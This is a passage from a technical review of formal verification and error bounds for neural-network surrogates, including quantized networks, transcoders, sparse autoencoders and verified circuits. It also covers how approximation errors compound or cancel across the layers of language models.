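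*SimCert* compares a pruned network with its original by replacing each removed neuron with one that outputs 0. The difference at that neuron is then the original neuron's whole output, which may be large.

Surrogates can also differ in their activation functions. Computing on encrypted data, for instance, requires polynomials in place of functions like ReLU. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to this case. If the polynomial is within $\epsilon$ of the original activation on the relevant range, the gap after the activation is the gap before it times a slope of the activation, plus at most $\epsilon$.

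Others follow the gap between two runs of one network on slightly different inputs, so the gap starts at the size of the input change instead of 0. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) adds a "relational neuron" for each difference between the runs. Athavale and colleagues handle networks with up to 500 ReLU neurons this way, compared with 15 for the best earlier method on the same property.

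For quantized networks that also round their activations, the evidence is mixed. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, enclosed the two networks separately and compared the results with the difference propagation of QEBVerif, a verifier from 2023. They used ten ACAS networks with 6, 8 or 10 bits. The table gives the average width of the interval for the error in an output, with input radii in units of 1/256:

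| Input radius | Separate zonotopes | Separate zonotopes with extra constraints | Difference propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175 | 112 | 74 |
| 19 | 512 | 327 | 194 |
| 26 | 1,108 | 706 | 435 |

Separate enclosures were better for small regions and difference propagation for large ones. Which method did better also depended on the number of bits. At radius 6 with 6 bits, the constrained zonotopes gave 5.1 and difference propagation gave 34.3. With 10 bits, they gave 3.7 and 2.8. Difference propagation seems to work better when the surrogate's error is small compared with the variation across the input region. But the tools also approximate ReLU and rounding differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of propagating the difference.

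At radius 19, going from 6 to 10 bits changed the separate bounds by less than 0.3%. Nearly all of their width comes from the size of the input region, so they hardly depend on how well the surrogate matches the original. The bounds from difference propagation did tighten with more bits. Still, all the bounds at that radius are far larger than the 0.05 tolerance in the ACAS benchmark for VeryDiff, which had the advantage of splitting the region.

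### Where compounding comes back

Each layer still multiplies the gap by $W$. If an analysis keeps only an interval for each coordinate of the gap, the radii are multiplied by $|W|$, as in the box around the difference. A zonotope avoids this growth in linear layers, but ReLU can reintroduce it.

Suppose every neuron can change sign in both networks, and each coordinate of the gap lies between $-d$ and $d$. After ReLU, VeryDiff's formula keeps half of the old gap and adds a separate error of up to $d/2$ for each neuron. These errors form a new box, and a random orthogonal matrix of width 100 in the next layer makes its sides about 8 times longer. The new errors alone then allow a gap of about $4d$ in each coordinate, and ten such layers multiply the bound by about a million. But if the two networks have the same weights in these layers, the true gap doesn't grow in Euclidean length. This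 follows immediately from the product bound.

This example is extreme, since usually few neurons can change sign when the input region is small. More can change sign in a wider region, which helps explain why the bounds from difference propagation grew about 51-fold in the quantized networks while the radius grew less than ninefold.

Teuber and colleagues also found that following the gap helped less in networks with four hidden layers than in networks with two. They suspect the wrapping effect, but the weight differences were also larger in the deeper networks, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. In small classifiers of rice grains, the median speedup was more than 100-fold when the total weight difference was small, and it fell as the difference grew. They advise anyone who plans to verify equivalence to make networks wider instead of deeper. *SimCert* also reports a weaker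 result for a deeper network, although its guarantees cover only a stated share of the inputs. For a guarantee on half the inputs, the certified radius was 43% smaller for a digit classifier with four layers than for one with three.

Adding zeros can make up for missing neurons, but it doesn't help when the surrogate has a different architecture and its neurons compute different things from the original's. For example, the hidden features of a transcoder have no counterparts among the neurons of the MLP block it replaces, so $W - \hat W$ has no useful meaning within the block. We can still follow the gap from one block's output to the next, but the error that each block adds has to come from a separate bound on how far the transcoder can be from the MLP.

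## Guarantees for interpretable stand-ins

When a proof about an interpretable surrogate gives a weak result, the surrogate may be a poor approximation or the bound may just be loose. These explanations are easiest to tell apart in models small enough that one can calculate the true error and compare it with the bound.

### Shorter proofs about a tiny transformer

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove how often their models correctly pick the largest of four numbers without running all 16.8 million inputs. Each model has one attention layer with a single head, and no MLP. They first worked out how the models solve the task. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. The attention weight rises about 3.4-fold each time a number increases by one. A direct path from the last number to the output contributes almost nothing.

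They then used this explanation to shorten the proof:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| The same, but bounding the leftover one factor at a time | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The computation needed for the cubic proof grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. The proof only checks sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the model is right on all the simpler sequences made from a sequence's numbers, it is right on that sequence too. The proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

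The sub-cubic proof groups together all numbers far enough below the largest instead of checking every choice of the third number, and it assumes the worst case for each part of the calculation separately. It also proves nothing about sequences whose second-largest number is too close to the largest, which are about 7% of the total for one model.

In models this small, the low-rank versions save no computation. In larger models, they would reduce the computation needed to check the attention scores, but the total computation would still grow at the same rate because Gross and colleagues found no such shortcut for the part that copies numbers into the output.

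### The rank-one example

The attention scores form a 64 × 64 matrix, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. It is a product of four matrices,

$$S = A\,Q\,K^\top B^\top,$$

where $A$ and $B$ hold the vectors that represent the 64 numbers and $Q$ and $K$ are the head's learned weights. On average over the 151 models, the largest singular value of $S$ is about 7,800 and the second largest is about 13. So $S$ is almost rank one, with every row containing nearly the same rising sequence of scores.

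A low-rank surrogate seems ideal here, but measuring its error by multiplying the four matrices together would require the heavy computation that the proof is supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues therefore approximated each factor separately. They split $A$ and $B$ each into two rank-one parts and a leftover, and $Q$ and $K$ each into one rank-one part and a leftover. Multiplying out gives 36 terms, 35 of which have rank one and take little compute to calculate exactly. The proof has to bound the remaining term, $A'Q'K'^\top B'^\top$, which is the product of the four leftovers.

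Adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the attention weights, so the error that matters is the largest difference between two entries in the same row. For one model, they bounded it in several ways. The last column converts each value into a difference between two input numbers, using the average rise in the score per step:

| Method | Bound on the error | Equivalent difference between two numbers |
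|---|---|---|
| Multiply the four leftovers together (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Take absolute values after multiplying some of them | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Take absolute values one factor at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | about 400 |

(The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is very cheap to calculate and is never smaller than the largest singular value.)

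If the scores rise evenly, the true error could never make a smaller number receive more attention than a larger one. With a bound of 97, the proof still has to allow for that possibility whenever two numbers are less than about 14 apart. With a bound of 2,732, it has to do so for every pair of different numbers, since no two inputs differ by more than 63.

We saw the same overestimates in whole networks. The product of singular values is a product bound, and taking absolute values one factor at a time is the interval-box calculation.

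The true error here is known to be 1.85, so the failure clearly lies in the bound. With the direct path approximated the same way in both proofs, loosening the error bound from 5.67 to 97 also lowered this model's guaranteed accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%. Gross and colleagues call the guarantee that results from composing the errors in the worst way trivial. That fits the bound of 2,732, but 29.3% is still far above the 1.6% expected from random guessing. The near-zero guarantees mentioned in the first section came from approximating the direct path, not the attention scores.

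The guarantee also depends on how well the surrogate fits the model. Among proofs that approximated $S$ by a rank-one matrix and bounded the remainder by its largest singular value, models whose scores were closer to rank one tended to get better guarantees. Closeness to rank one accounted for about 41% of the variation between models.

### Is there a short reason why noise doesn't compound?

Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. The leftover errors look like random numbers, and the explanation of the model doesn't cover how they combine. A proof that doesn't multiply them out therefore has to assume they combine in the worst possible way.

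To test how random the four leftovers are, the team replaced their entries with random ones of the same size. The error was then about 1.31 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The real error of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the leftovers have some structure. The errors were larger for larger numbers, possibly because large maxima usually have more space below them in the training data, so a little noise there does less harm. But 1.85 is much closer to the average error with random entries than to the worst case.

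They speculate that in many cases no short, human-readable explanation exists for why such errors don't compound across layers. For random matrices in general, the short explanation is that their most stretched directions rarely line up. But this is only true of most matrices, and the proof has to cover these four in particular. Checking that they are not an exception may take as much work as multiplying them.

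The evidence for the conjecture is limited. Gross and colleagues looked in one small architecture for a tight bound that takes little compute and didn't find one, but somebody else might. The four factors also belong to a single attention head with no nonlinearity between them, so it is always possible to multiply them together, and for matrices of this size that takes almost no compute. The layers of a deep network usually can't be multiplied together like this, so the problem could be worse there.

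The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. It values the work mainly as a starting point for alternatives, such as heuristic estimates of the error.

### Networks that combine permutations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, applied the same approach to a setting where a weak proof could reveal a wrong explanation. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, which gives 14,400 possible inputs.

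Wu and colleagues found a more detailed explanation of how these networks work than other researchers had proposed. The permutations rearrange a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has a neuron for every ordered pair of these vectors, and these neurons all use the same additional direction to turn vectors into numbers.

For each trained network, they built a surrogate that follows this description exactly, and then:

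1. They calculated by how much the surrogate's score for the correct answer exceeds its score for any other.
2. They bounded how much of that lead the difference between the surrogate and the original could remove.
3. They counted the inputs on which the lead is larger than the possible loss. On these inputs the original must also be correct.

The first step takes little compute because the surrogate treats all inputs alike, apart from relabeling the permutations. Its lead is the same on every input, so running it on one is enough. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input.

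The guarantees averaged 50.4%, but few networks were near that average. For 45 of the 100 networks the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, and for about half it guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks that failed really do work differently. In some, neurons in the same group had different directions when they should have shared one. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. In other networks, some pairs of vectors had no neuron.

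So these failures came mostly from the surrogate. Among the 55 networks without either deviation, the average guarantee was 91.7%. This figure may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the team found the deviations by examining networks for which the proof had failed.

It is less clear why an older explanation did badly. According to it, the permutations fall into classes called cosets, and each neuron responds in the same way to all members of a class. This is approximately true of every network in the study, but it leaves many of the weights unspecified. A proof based on it has to assume the worst about those weights, and could guarantee no more than 0% accuracy for any of the 100 networks. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence against the explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a precise surrogate requires choices, and theirs may have been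 more pessimistic than necessary.

A tight guarantee is much more informative. Earlier researchers had tested the coset explanation by changing parts of the network and observing how the output changed. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network to which the explanation cannot apply, and the results still appeared to support it. A guarantee near 100% can't give this kind of false support, because it requires the surrogate to be close to the original on nearly every input.

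These networks have only one hidden layer, so errors cannot compound. The results support using proofs to check an explanation, but they don't show that such proofs would work for deep networks.

### Certifying single layers of a language model

Ladner and Althoff studied surrogates that interpretability researchers use, for models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. These included sparse autoencoders as well as transcoders. A sparse autoencoder turns the state at a layer into a small number of active features and rebuilds the state from them, so it is a surrogate for a layer that returns its input unchanged. The sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 have 24,576 features and rebuild a state with 768 coordinates.

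For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff picked a target word and created variants of the text before it, for example by swapping one word for a synonym. They ran the variants through the model, recorded the target word's state at each layer, and drew the smallest box containing those states. A zonotope-based verifier gave an upper bound on the surrogate's largest error in any coordinate, anywhere in the box. An attack that searched the same box for points with large errors gave a lower bound. On a laptop, verification typically took about 1.4 minutes for each sentence and layer.

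For GPT-2's autoencoder, the certified error was typically below 1 at layer 1 and rose in later layers. It was generally larger for transcoders, which have to imitate a real computation. The other model families also had larger errors in deeper layers.

The lower bounds also rose with depth. The attack found actual points in the later boxes where the surrogate was far off, so looser verification can't be the whole explanation. However, the errors are measured in absolute terms. If states in later layers are larger or vary more between paraphrases, the error could rise even if the surrogate's relative accuracy stayed the same. The rise also isn't an example of errors compounding from one surrogate layer to the next, because each layer got its own box, drawn around recorded states.

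#### Most of the box is not text

The attack searched the whole box. Each of the box's 768 coordinates can take its most extreme value independently, so nearly all of the box may be far from the recorded states. At layer 6, the autoencoder had an average of 74 active features on the original sentence, but 8,433 features, about a third of the dictionary, could become active somewhere in the box. Rewording a sentence is unlikely to have that much effect.

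So the cause may be the region rather than the bound or the surrogate. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct states that occur when the model reads text, and it may do that well while failing badly at the corners of the box. Testing it on many real paraphrases would help settle this, though it wouldn't give a guarantee.

The bound is also loose, especially for some kinds of surrogate. The autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features. When the paraphrases differed by one synonym, there were 5,336 features that the verifier couldn't place inside or outside the top 32. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, there were 131,037. With one synonym changed, the median certified error at layer 1 was about 4 times the error found by attack. With the whole sentence rewritten, it was about 10 times.

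Gemma's surrogates pose a different problem because their features stay at zero until the input passes a threshold, then jump to a positive value. A verifier can enclose such a surrogate, but whenever the threshold lies inside a feature's input range, the enclosure has to include the whole jump, which makes it wide.

#### Training the surrogate for verification

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder with a loss that includes the size of the enclosed set of errors. This lowered the certified error by about 90%, to a median of around 50. (They also report that the volume of the error set shrank by a factor of about $10^{779}$. This sounds like much more, but it is roughly what one gets by raising a tenfold reduction to the 768th power.)

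A certified error of 50 is still far larger than the boxes' median radius of 0.69. A surrogate that ignored its input and always returned the center of the box would be off by at most the radius. Within a single box, the guarantee is therefore too weak to show that the autoencoder responds to its input at all, although no single constant would work for all sentences.

They also tried boxes with the same radius in every coordinate:

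| Radius of the box | Median certified error, original autoencoder | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

For the smallest boxes, retraining made the certified error almost three times as large. The retrained autoencoder's error also changed little between radius 0.01 and 0.05. This suggests that much of it is the ordinary error in rebuilding the state, and so belongs to the surrogate. For larger boxes the certified error explodes, and there the verifier is probably responsible for a large part of it. (The largest values are only rough, because the search for the smallest provable error proceeds by doubling and halving.)

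Retraining also reduced the average number of active features on the original sentence from 74 to 14. Ladner and Althoff think this makes the autoencoder more interpretable. But fewer features may also carry less information, and the two researchers acknowledge that the reconstruction of the original sentences got slightly worse.

#### Which features survive

People reading the features care more about which ones are active than about the exact reconstruction. Ladner and Althoff therefore asked how many of the 20 strongest features on the original sentence stay among the 20 strongest everywhere in the box. Even after retraining, they could prove this for only 2 or 3 features.

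The check behind this number may undercount the surviving features. For each feature, it takes the lowest value the feature can have in the box and counts how many other features can reach that value. If at least 20 can, the feature doesn't count as safe. But the other features may reach their highest values at different points in the box, so there may be no single point where 20 of them overtake this one.

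The attack shows that the instability is partly real, at least inside the boxes. For one-word changes, it reduced the overlap of GPT-2's original autoencoder to about 8 or 9 of the 20 features in the worst layer. The transcoder's overlap stayed at about 16, although its certified output error was larger. So a small reconstruction error and a stable set of features are different goals.

Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number of provable features mainly to the language model. GPT-2 changes its most likely next token for 21% of the one-word paraphrases, and if its computation changes, an accurate surrogate's features should change too. This is reasonable, but it probably explains only part of the result. The prediction stays the same for the other 79% of paraphrases, and the oversized box and the cautious check both reduce the number of provable features.

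### Chaining the blocks together

Each of these guarantees covers one layer, and only for states inside a box drawn around the recorded ones. They don't guarantee that a new paraphrase would produce a state inside the box. Ladner and Althoff propose a way to fill this gap, in effect by proving the region premise one block at a time.

Let $B_k$ be the box for the states that enter block $k$. Suppose $B_1$ contains every allowed variant of the input, and a verifier proves, for each $k$, that block $k$ sends every point of $B_k$ into $B_{k+1}$. Then no allowed variant can produce a state outside its box, and all the single-layer guarantees hold at once. The verifier only has to handle one block at a time, so this could work for models much too large to verify whole.

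At present the chain doesn't close. Ladner and Althoff report that their boxes are still too small, by a factor of about 5 at layer 6 of GPT-2. They suggest four remedies:

- **Spend more time on verification.** A tighter enclosure of a block's output may fit into the next box.
- **Enlarge the next box.** This also enlarges the outputs of that block, so later boxes may have to grow too. It also weakens the guarantees for the surrogates. In the table of equal-radius boxes, widening the box fivefold from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the certified error about 160-fold for the original autoencoder and 190-fold for the retrained one.
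- **Retrain the language model.** Blocks that react less to changes in their input have smaller output sets. But the proof would then be about a different model from the one that people wanted to understand.
- **Tighten the earlier boxes.** An improvement in one block makes the next block's input smaller, so it can help all the way down the chain.

Retraining only the surrogates doesn't help here, because the chain follows the states of the original model. The wrapping effect is also unavoidable in this scheme, since each block's output has to be enclosed in a new upright box. The experiments drew boxes only for the target word, but attention mixes in information from all earlier words, so a complete chain would need boxes for their states too.

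A closed chain would give each layer's error on the original model's states, which is enough for reading off features while the original model runs. It would not bound the end-to-end error of a model with all its surrogates inserted. Bounding that error also requires either the back-to-front telescoping bound, with Lipschitz constants for the surrogate network's later layers, or a direct bound on the gap. The surrogates with jumps have no Lipschitz constants.

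### Circuits that a verifier approves

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified the whole surrogate against the whole network, so they didn't need to work with layer errors. Their surrogates are circuits, which keep some of the original's neurons or filters and fix the rest at constant values, such as zero. They joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to check whether the two outputs always stay within a chosen tolerance of each other in a region around some images.

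To find a circuit, they started with the full network and tried to remove one component at a time. If the verifier could still prove the guarantee, they left the component out, and otherwise they kept it. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked the tolerance only on sampled inputs:

| Images | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Sampled circuits that also hold on the region | Time per proved circuit |
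|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small color photos | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 min |
| Runway images | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 min |

All the proved circuits hold on the whole region because their search never accepts a step without a proof. The sampled search took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed when tested on the whole region.

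The failure here probably lies in the sampled circuits, not in the verifier. The verifier approved slightly larger circuits over the same input region, so neither imprecision at this circuit size nor the size of the region can explain the failure.

Hadad and colleagues also tested circuits by letting the removed components take any values that the original network could give them on the region, rather than fixing them at a constant. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting these components to zero or to their average passed this test. Circuits that were proved to pass it were about the same size.

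A loose bound affects this search differently than it affects a transcoder or an autoencoder. If the verifier can't certify that a component can be removed, the component stays, so the circuit is larger than necessary but keeps its guarantee. To see how much larger, Hadad and colleagues looked for small sets of components that cannot all be removed together. Under suitable conditions on the test, every valid circuit must contain at least one component from each set, which gives a lower limit on its size. In some runs, the circuit they had found was exactly this size.

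Without those conditions, removing one component at a time can miss a smaller circuit because errors can cancel. In one of their toy examples, two components carry the same signal and cancel each other in the output. Removing either one changes the output, so a search that only tries single removals would keep both, even though removing both leaves the output unchanged.

Verifying everything together limits scale. The circuits have between about 5 and 70 components, in standard benchmark networks for verifiers, and some took 90 minutes to find. Ladner and Althoff could handle layers of real language models because they looked at one layer at a time, but this leaves the problem of joining the layers. Hadad and colleagues also had more freedom, since they could choose any circuit that passed. Someone certifying an existing transcoder has to either accept its features as they are or retrain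 it and check that the new features are still meaningful.

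## How errors grow on ordinary inputs

A worst-case bound must hold for every input in its region. People who compress networks mostly measure errors on real data, where they usually grow much more slowly than the bounds allow.

### Noise that fades in image networks

In *Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach* (2018), Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge, Behnam Neyshabur and Yi Zhang took a 19-layer network trained on small color photos and added random noise to the input of one layer. The noise was a tenth as long as that input. The resulting error shrank rapidly, relative to the size of the states, as it passed through the later layers. They called this property noise stability.

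Noise can fade like this when the signal lies in directions that a layer stretches strongly and most of the noise doesn't. Suppose a layer with 100 inputs stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and leaves lengths in the other 99 directions unchanged. A signal along the stretched direction becomes 10 times longer. Random noise spreads evenly over all 100 directions, so its squared length grows by a factor of only $(100+99)/100$, and its length by about 1.4. Relative to the signal, the noise is about 7 times smaller. The product bound has to use the factor of 10 for the error too, because an error could point along the stretched direction.

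Rounding a network's weights doesn't produce random noise of this kind, so the errors it causes might behave differently.

### How rounding errors add up in a language model

In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 64 transformer blocks, to a 4-bit format without further training. They ran the original and rounded models on the same text. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points.

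The small size of the rounding errors can't be the whole explanation. Rounding changed each weight matrix by about 9.5% of its size, both in the trained model and in an untrained copy with random weights. Yet by the last block, the gap between the original and quantized models' states was 5.5 times as large in the untrained copy as in the trained model, or 6.7 times as large relative to the size of the state. In four other models, the relative gap was between 3.7 and 7.9 times as large without training.

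Even in the untrained copy, the gap grew roughly as the block number to the power 0.8, not exponentially, so it was about 28 times as large after 64 blocks as after one. The residual form of the telescoping bound, with a branch constant of just 0.5, would allow an error from the first block to grow by a factor of about 120 billion.

#### The exact formula

Let $\Delta_k$ be the gap between the two models' states after block $k$. Each block adds an update to its input, and $\eta_k$ is the difference between the updates in the two models. Then $\Delta_k = \Delta_{k-1} + \eta_k$, and squaring the lengths gives

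$$\|\Delta_k\|^2 = \|\Delta_{k-1}\|^2 + \|\eta_k\|^2 + 2\,\Delta_{k-1}\cdot\eta_k.$$

The dot product at the end is positive if the update error points the same way as the inherited gap, zero if they are perpendicular, and negative if they oppose each other. If all 64 update errors had length 1, the final gap would be 64 if they all pointed the same way and $\sqrt{64} = 8$ if each were perpendicular to the gap before it.

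The dot product was almost exactly zero in every block of the untrained model but mostly negative in the trained one. Over the first 48 blocks, this opposition, which Chen and colleagues call counteraction, canceled 50.2% of the total that the terms $\|\eta_k\|^2$ added.

States also change in size from block to block, so a second formula tracks the relative error $R_k = \|\Delta_k\|/\|a_k\|$, where $a_k$ is the original's state. If the original's block adds $u_k$ to its state, then

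$$R_k^2 - R_{k-1}^2 = \frac{\|u_k\|^2}{\|a_k\|^2}\left(\frac{\|\eta_k\|^2}{\|u_k\|^2} - R_{k-1}^2\right) + \frac{2\,\Delta_{k-1}\cdot\eta_k}{\|a_k\|^2} - \frac{2\,a_{k-1}\cdot u_k}{\|a_k\|^2}\,R_{k-1}^2.$$

This identity is exact. The first term raises the relative error when the update is less accurate than the state it joins. The middle term is the interaction between old and new errors. The last term lowers the relative error when the update points along the existing state and lengthens it. In trained Qwen3-32B, the interaction canceled 63.4% of the first term's contribution over all the blocks, and the lengthening of the state canceled another 18.4%. In the untrained copy, the two together canceled 0.09%.

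To test whether counteraction limits the error, Chen and colleagues reran the quantized model and altered the update errors in blocks 17 to 48. When they kept each error's length but made it perpendicular to the inherited gap, the final relative error was 2.94 times as large. When they reversed the errors that had opposed the gap, it was 8.41 times as large. Part of this increase is indirect, because the altered states also made later blocks produce larger update errors.

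#### The block responds to its own input error

An update error has two parts. One is the layer error, which is the effect of the block's rounded weights on the original's state. The other is the quantized block's response to the gap in its input. The two parts have similar sizes, but the response accounts for 99.9% of the opposition because the layer errors are nearly perpendicular to the inherited gap in every block.

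So a trained block tends to undo part of any small error it receives, as the branch $r(x) = -0.5x$ does in the earlier example. A proof could use this only by showing that the block partly undoes every error that can occur.

Chen and colleagues found counteraction in several model families and with three quantization methods. In the models they followed through training, it was almost absent at the start and grew over time. They don't know why it develops.

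#### From the last state to the next token

Averaged over three sources of text, the final relative error was about 0.245, and the vector entering the last layer had turned by about 12.5 degrees. The error was large enough to change the most likely next token at 8.3% to 12.7% of positions, depending on the text.

It might have changed more often. The model scores each token by the dot product of this vector with a vector for the token. When a vector in $d$ dimensions turns by a small angle $\alpha$ in a random direction, its angle to a fixed vector changes on average by only about

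$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(d-1)}}.$$

For Qwen3-32B, the formula predicts that the vector's angles to the token vectors change about 1/90 as much as the vector itself turns. The measured ratio was 1/79. But the formula assumes that the vector turns in a random direction. If it turned straight toward the vector of a wrong token, the angle between them would change by the full 12.5 degrees.

#### Positions where counteraction fails

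At a few positions in the text, the two models' states come to differ greatly in length. Chen and colleagues excluded a position from their averages if the lengths ever differed by more than half of the original's length, which removed about 0.28% of positions across models and texts. Including those positions lowered the average share of error growth that counteraction canceled from 50.4% to 30.4%, but barely changed the average final error, which rose from 0.147 to 0.148. The large differences in length ruined the prediction at some of these positions but not at others.

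### Smaller models and fewer bits

With fewer bits, the size of the model matters much more. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, quantized Qwen3 models of five sizes with the same method, GPTQ. The table gives the percentage of each model's accuracy above random guessing that survived, averaged over three kinds of task:

| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
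|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

To explain the differences at 3 bits, they measured how each block changes the error it inherits. They passed both models' states through the same original block and compared the squared relative error before and after. The ratio is the block's propagation gain $G_k$. If $Q_k$ is the squared relative error that the block's own rounded weights add, then

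$$R_k^2 \approx G_k R_{k-1}^2 + Q_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_L^2 \approx \sum_{k=1}^{L} Q_k \prod_{j>k} G_j.$$

This has the same form as the telescoping bound, with measured gains in place of Lipschitz constants. It leaves out the overlap between old and new errors, so it isn't a bound, but it closely reproduced the errors Zhou and colleagues observed.

In the smaller models, the gain stayed above 1 through the middle layers. The larger models mostly preserved the error or shrank it slightly, apart from a few isolated peaks. A gain of 1.1 per block, compounded over 28 blocks, would multiply the squared error by about 14 and the error itself by about 3.8. The larger models also tended to introduce less error in each block, so weaker amplification is only part of their advantage.

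The gain can exceed 1 even when a block counteracts the inherited error. Suppose the error and the block's response to it each have length 1, and their dot product is $-0.3$. The squared error after the block is $1 + 1 - 0.6 = 1.4$. The error grows because the response's own squared length adds 1, while its opposition to the error removes only 0.6.

The gains are imperfect evidence about model size because they compare total squared errors, which a few coordinates with very large values can dominate. Zhou and colleagues used a similar total over the whole model to predict which of two differently sized models would keep more of its accuracy. The predictions were right for 47.7% of pairs, about the same as chance, while predictions from medians over the coordinates were right for 88–89%. The medians also showed less accumulated error in larger models, which supports the general conclusion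 but doesn't confirm the individual gains.

### Models in which errors do compound

A looped transformer sends its state through the same stack of layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights. *LoopQuant* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) quantized such models to 4-bit weights and activations and tracked the relative error on grade-school math problems. With standard methods, the error jumped near the start of each new pass. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, one of these methods, QuaRot, produced a relative error above 1.2 for several layers after the first pass, which is larger than the error of 1 from replacing the state with zeros.

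The accuracy on these problems fell sharply for some methods:

| Method (4-bit weights and activations) | Ouro-1.4B-thinking | Ouro-2.6B-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Not quantized | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| FlatQuant | 41.5% | 57.3% |
| QuaRot | 29.4% | 58.7% |
| DartQuant | 6.5% | 20.9% |
| LoopQuant | 60.9% | 72.0% |

The new method, LoopQuant, adjusts the quantization using the states from every pass, which contain errors from earlier passes. Its success shows that much of the damage can be avoided without using more bits.

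Looping may make compounding worse because every pass uses the same rounded weights. Four perpendicular errors of length 1 add up to an error of length 2, while the same error added four times reaches length 4 if nothing shrinks it. The states differ from pass to pass, so real errors should fall somewhere in between. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their models with ordinary transformers of the same depth, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the error comes from looping.

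Early errors don't always do the most damage. Zhao and colleagues ran the model Huginn for six passes and looked for the best way to give half the passes 4-bit activations and the other half 8-bit ones. Their method assigned 4 bits to the first three passes and 8 bits to the last three, which worked better than the other divisions they tried. From the telescoping bound, we would expect the opposite whenever passes can stretch errors. One possible explanation is that later passes in this model correct much of the earlier error.

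#### Rounding the state itself

Some ways of running a network also make rounding errors accumulate. In *When Can Depth Replace Precision?*, Soltanalian (2026) considers a residual network that rounds its whole state after every layer. Suppose the state starts at 0, each of 1,000 layers adds 0.001, and the state is always rounded to a multiple of 0.01. The first layer's result of 0.001 rounds back to 0, and so does every later one, so the final state is 0 instead of 1.

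The remedy is to store what rounding removes and add it to the next update. Small updates then accumulate until they are large enough to change the rounded state, and the final error is at most 0.005. The rounding errors cancel by construction on every input, so a proof can rely on the cancellation. If the updates depend on the state, the network can still amplify the remaining error, but the rounding error no longer grows in proportion to the number of layers.

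#### Replacing every MLP at once

In the available measurements, replacing all the MLP blocks of a language model with transcoders changes its output more than 4-bit rounding does. With transcoders, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the prompts that Ameisen and colleagues used, compared with 87–92% of positions for 4-bit Qwen3-32B. The models, the difficulty of the texts and the sizes of the layer errors all differ, so these figures can't show which kind of error compounds more.

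Transcoders may do worse, though. Counteraction comes from the way a trained block responds to errors in its input. A quantized block has nearly the same weights as the original, so it probably responds in nearly the same way. A transcoder learns to match the MLP's output on the original model's states, and that training doesn't directly reward it for responding correctly to a small error. Measuring the dot product of the inherited gap and each block's update error in a model with transcoders would test this.

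When Ameisen and colleagues analyze a single prompt, they add back the error that each transcoder made on it, so the model with transcoders reproduces the original exactly on that prompt. These corrections are constants recorded from that one prompt, so they don't make this model accurate on other prompts.

### What small errors on data leave open

When errors stay small on data but a bound allows enormous ones, the bound is pessimistic for ordinary inputs. The true worst-case error could still lie anywhere between the largest error seen on data and the bound.

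Both outcomes occur in smaller networks. In some of the image classifiers that Krukowski and colleagues tested, affine arithmetic showed that the interval boxes were too pessimistic. But most of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues selected on sampled inputs violated the tolerance somewhere in the surrounding region.

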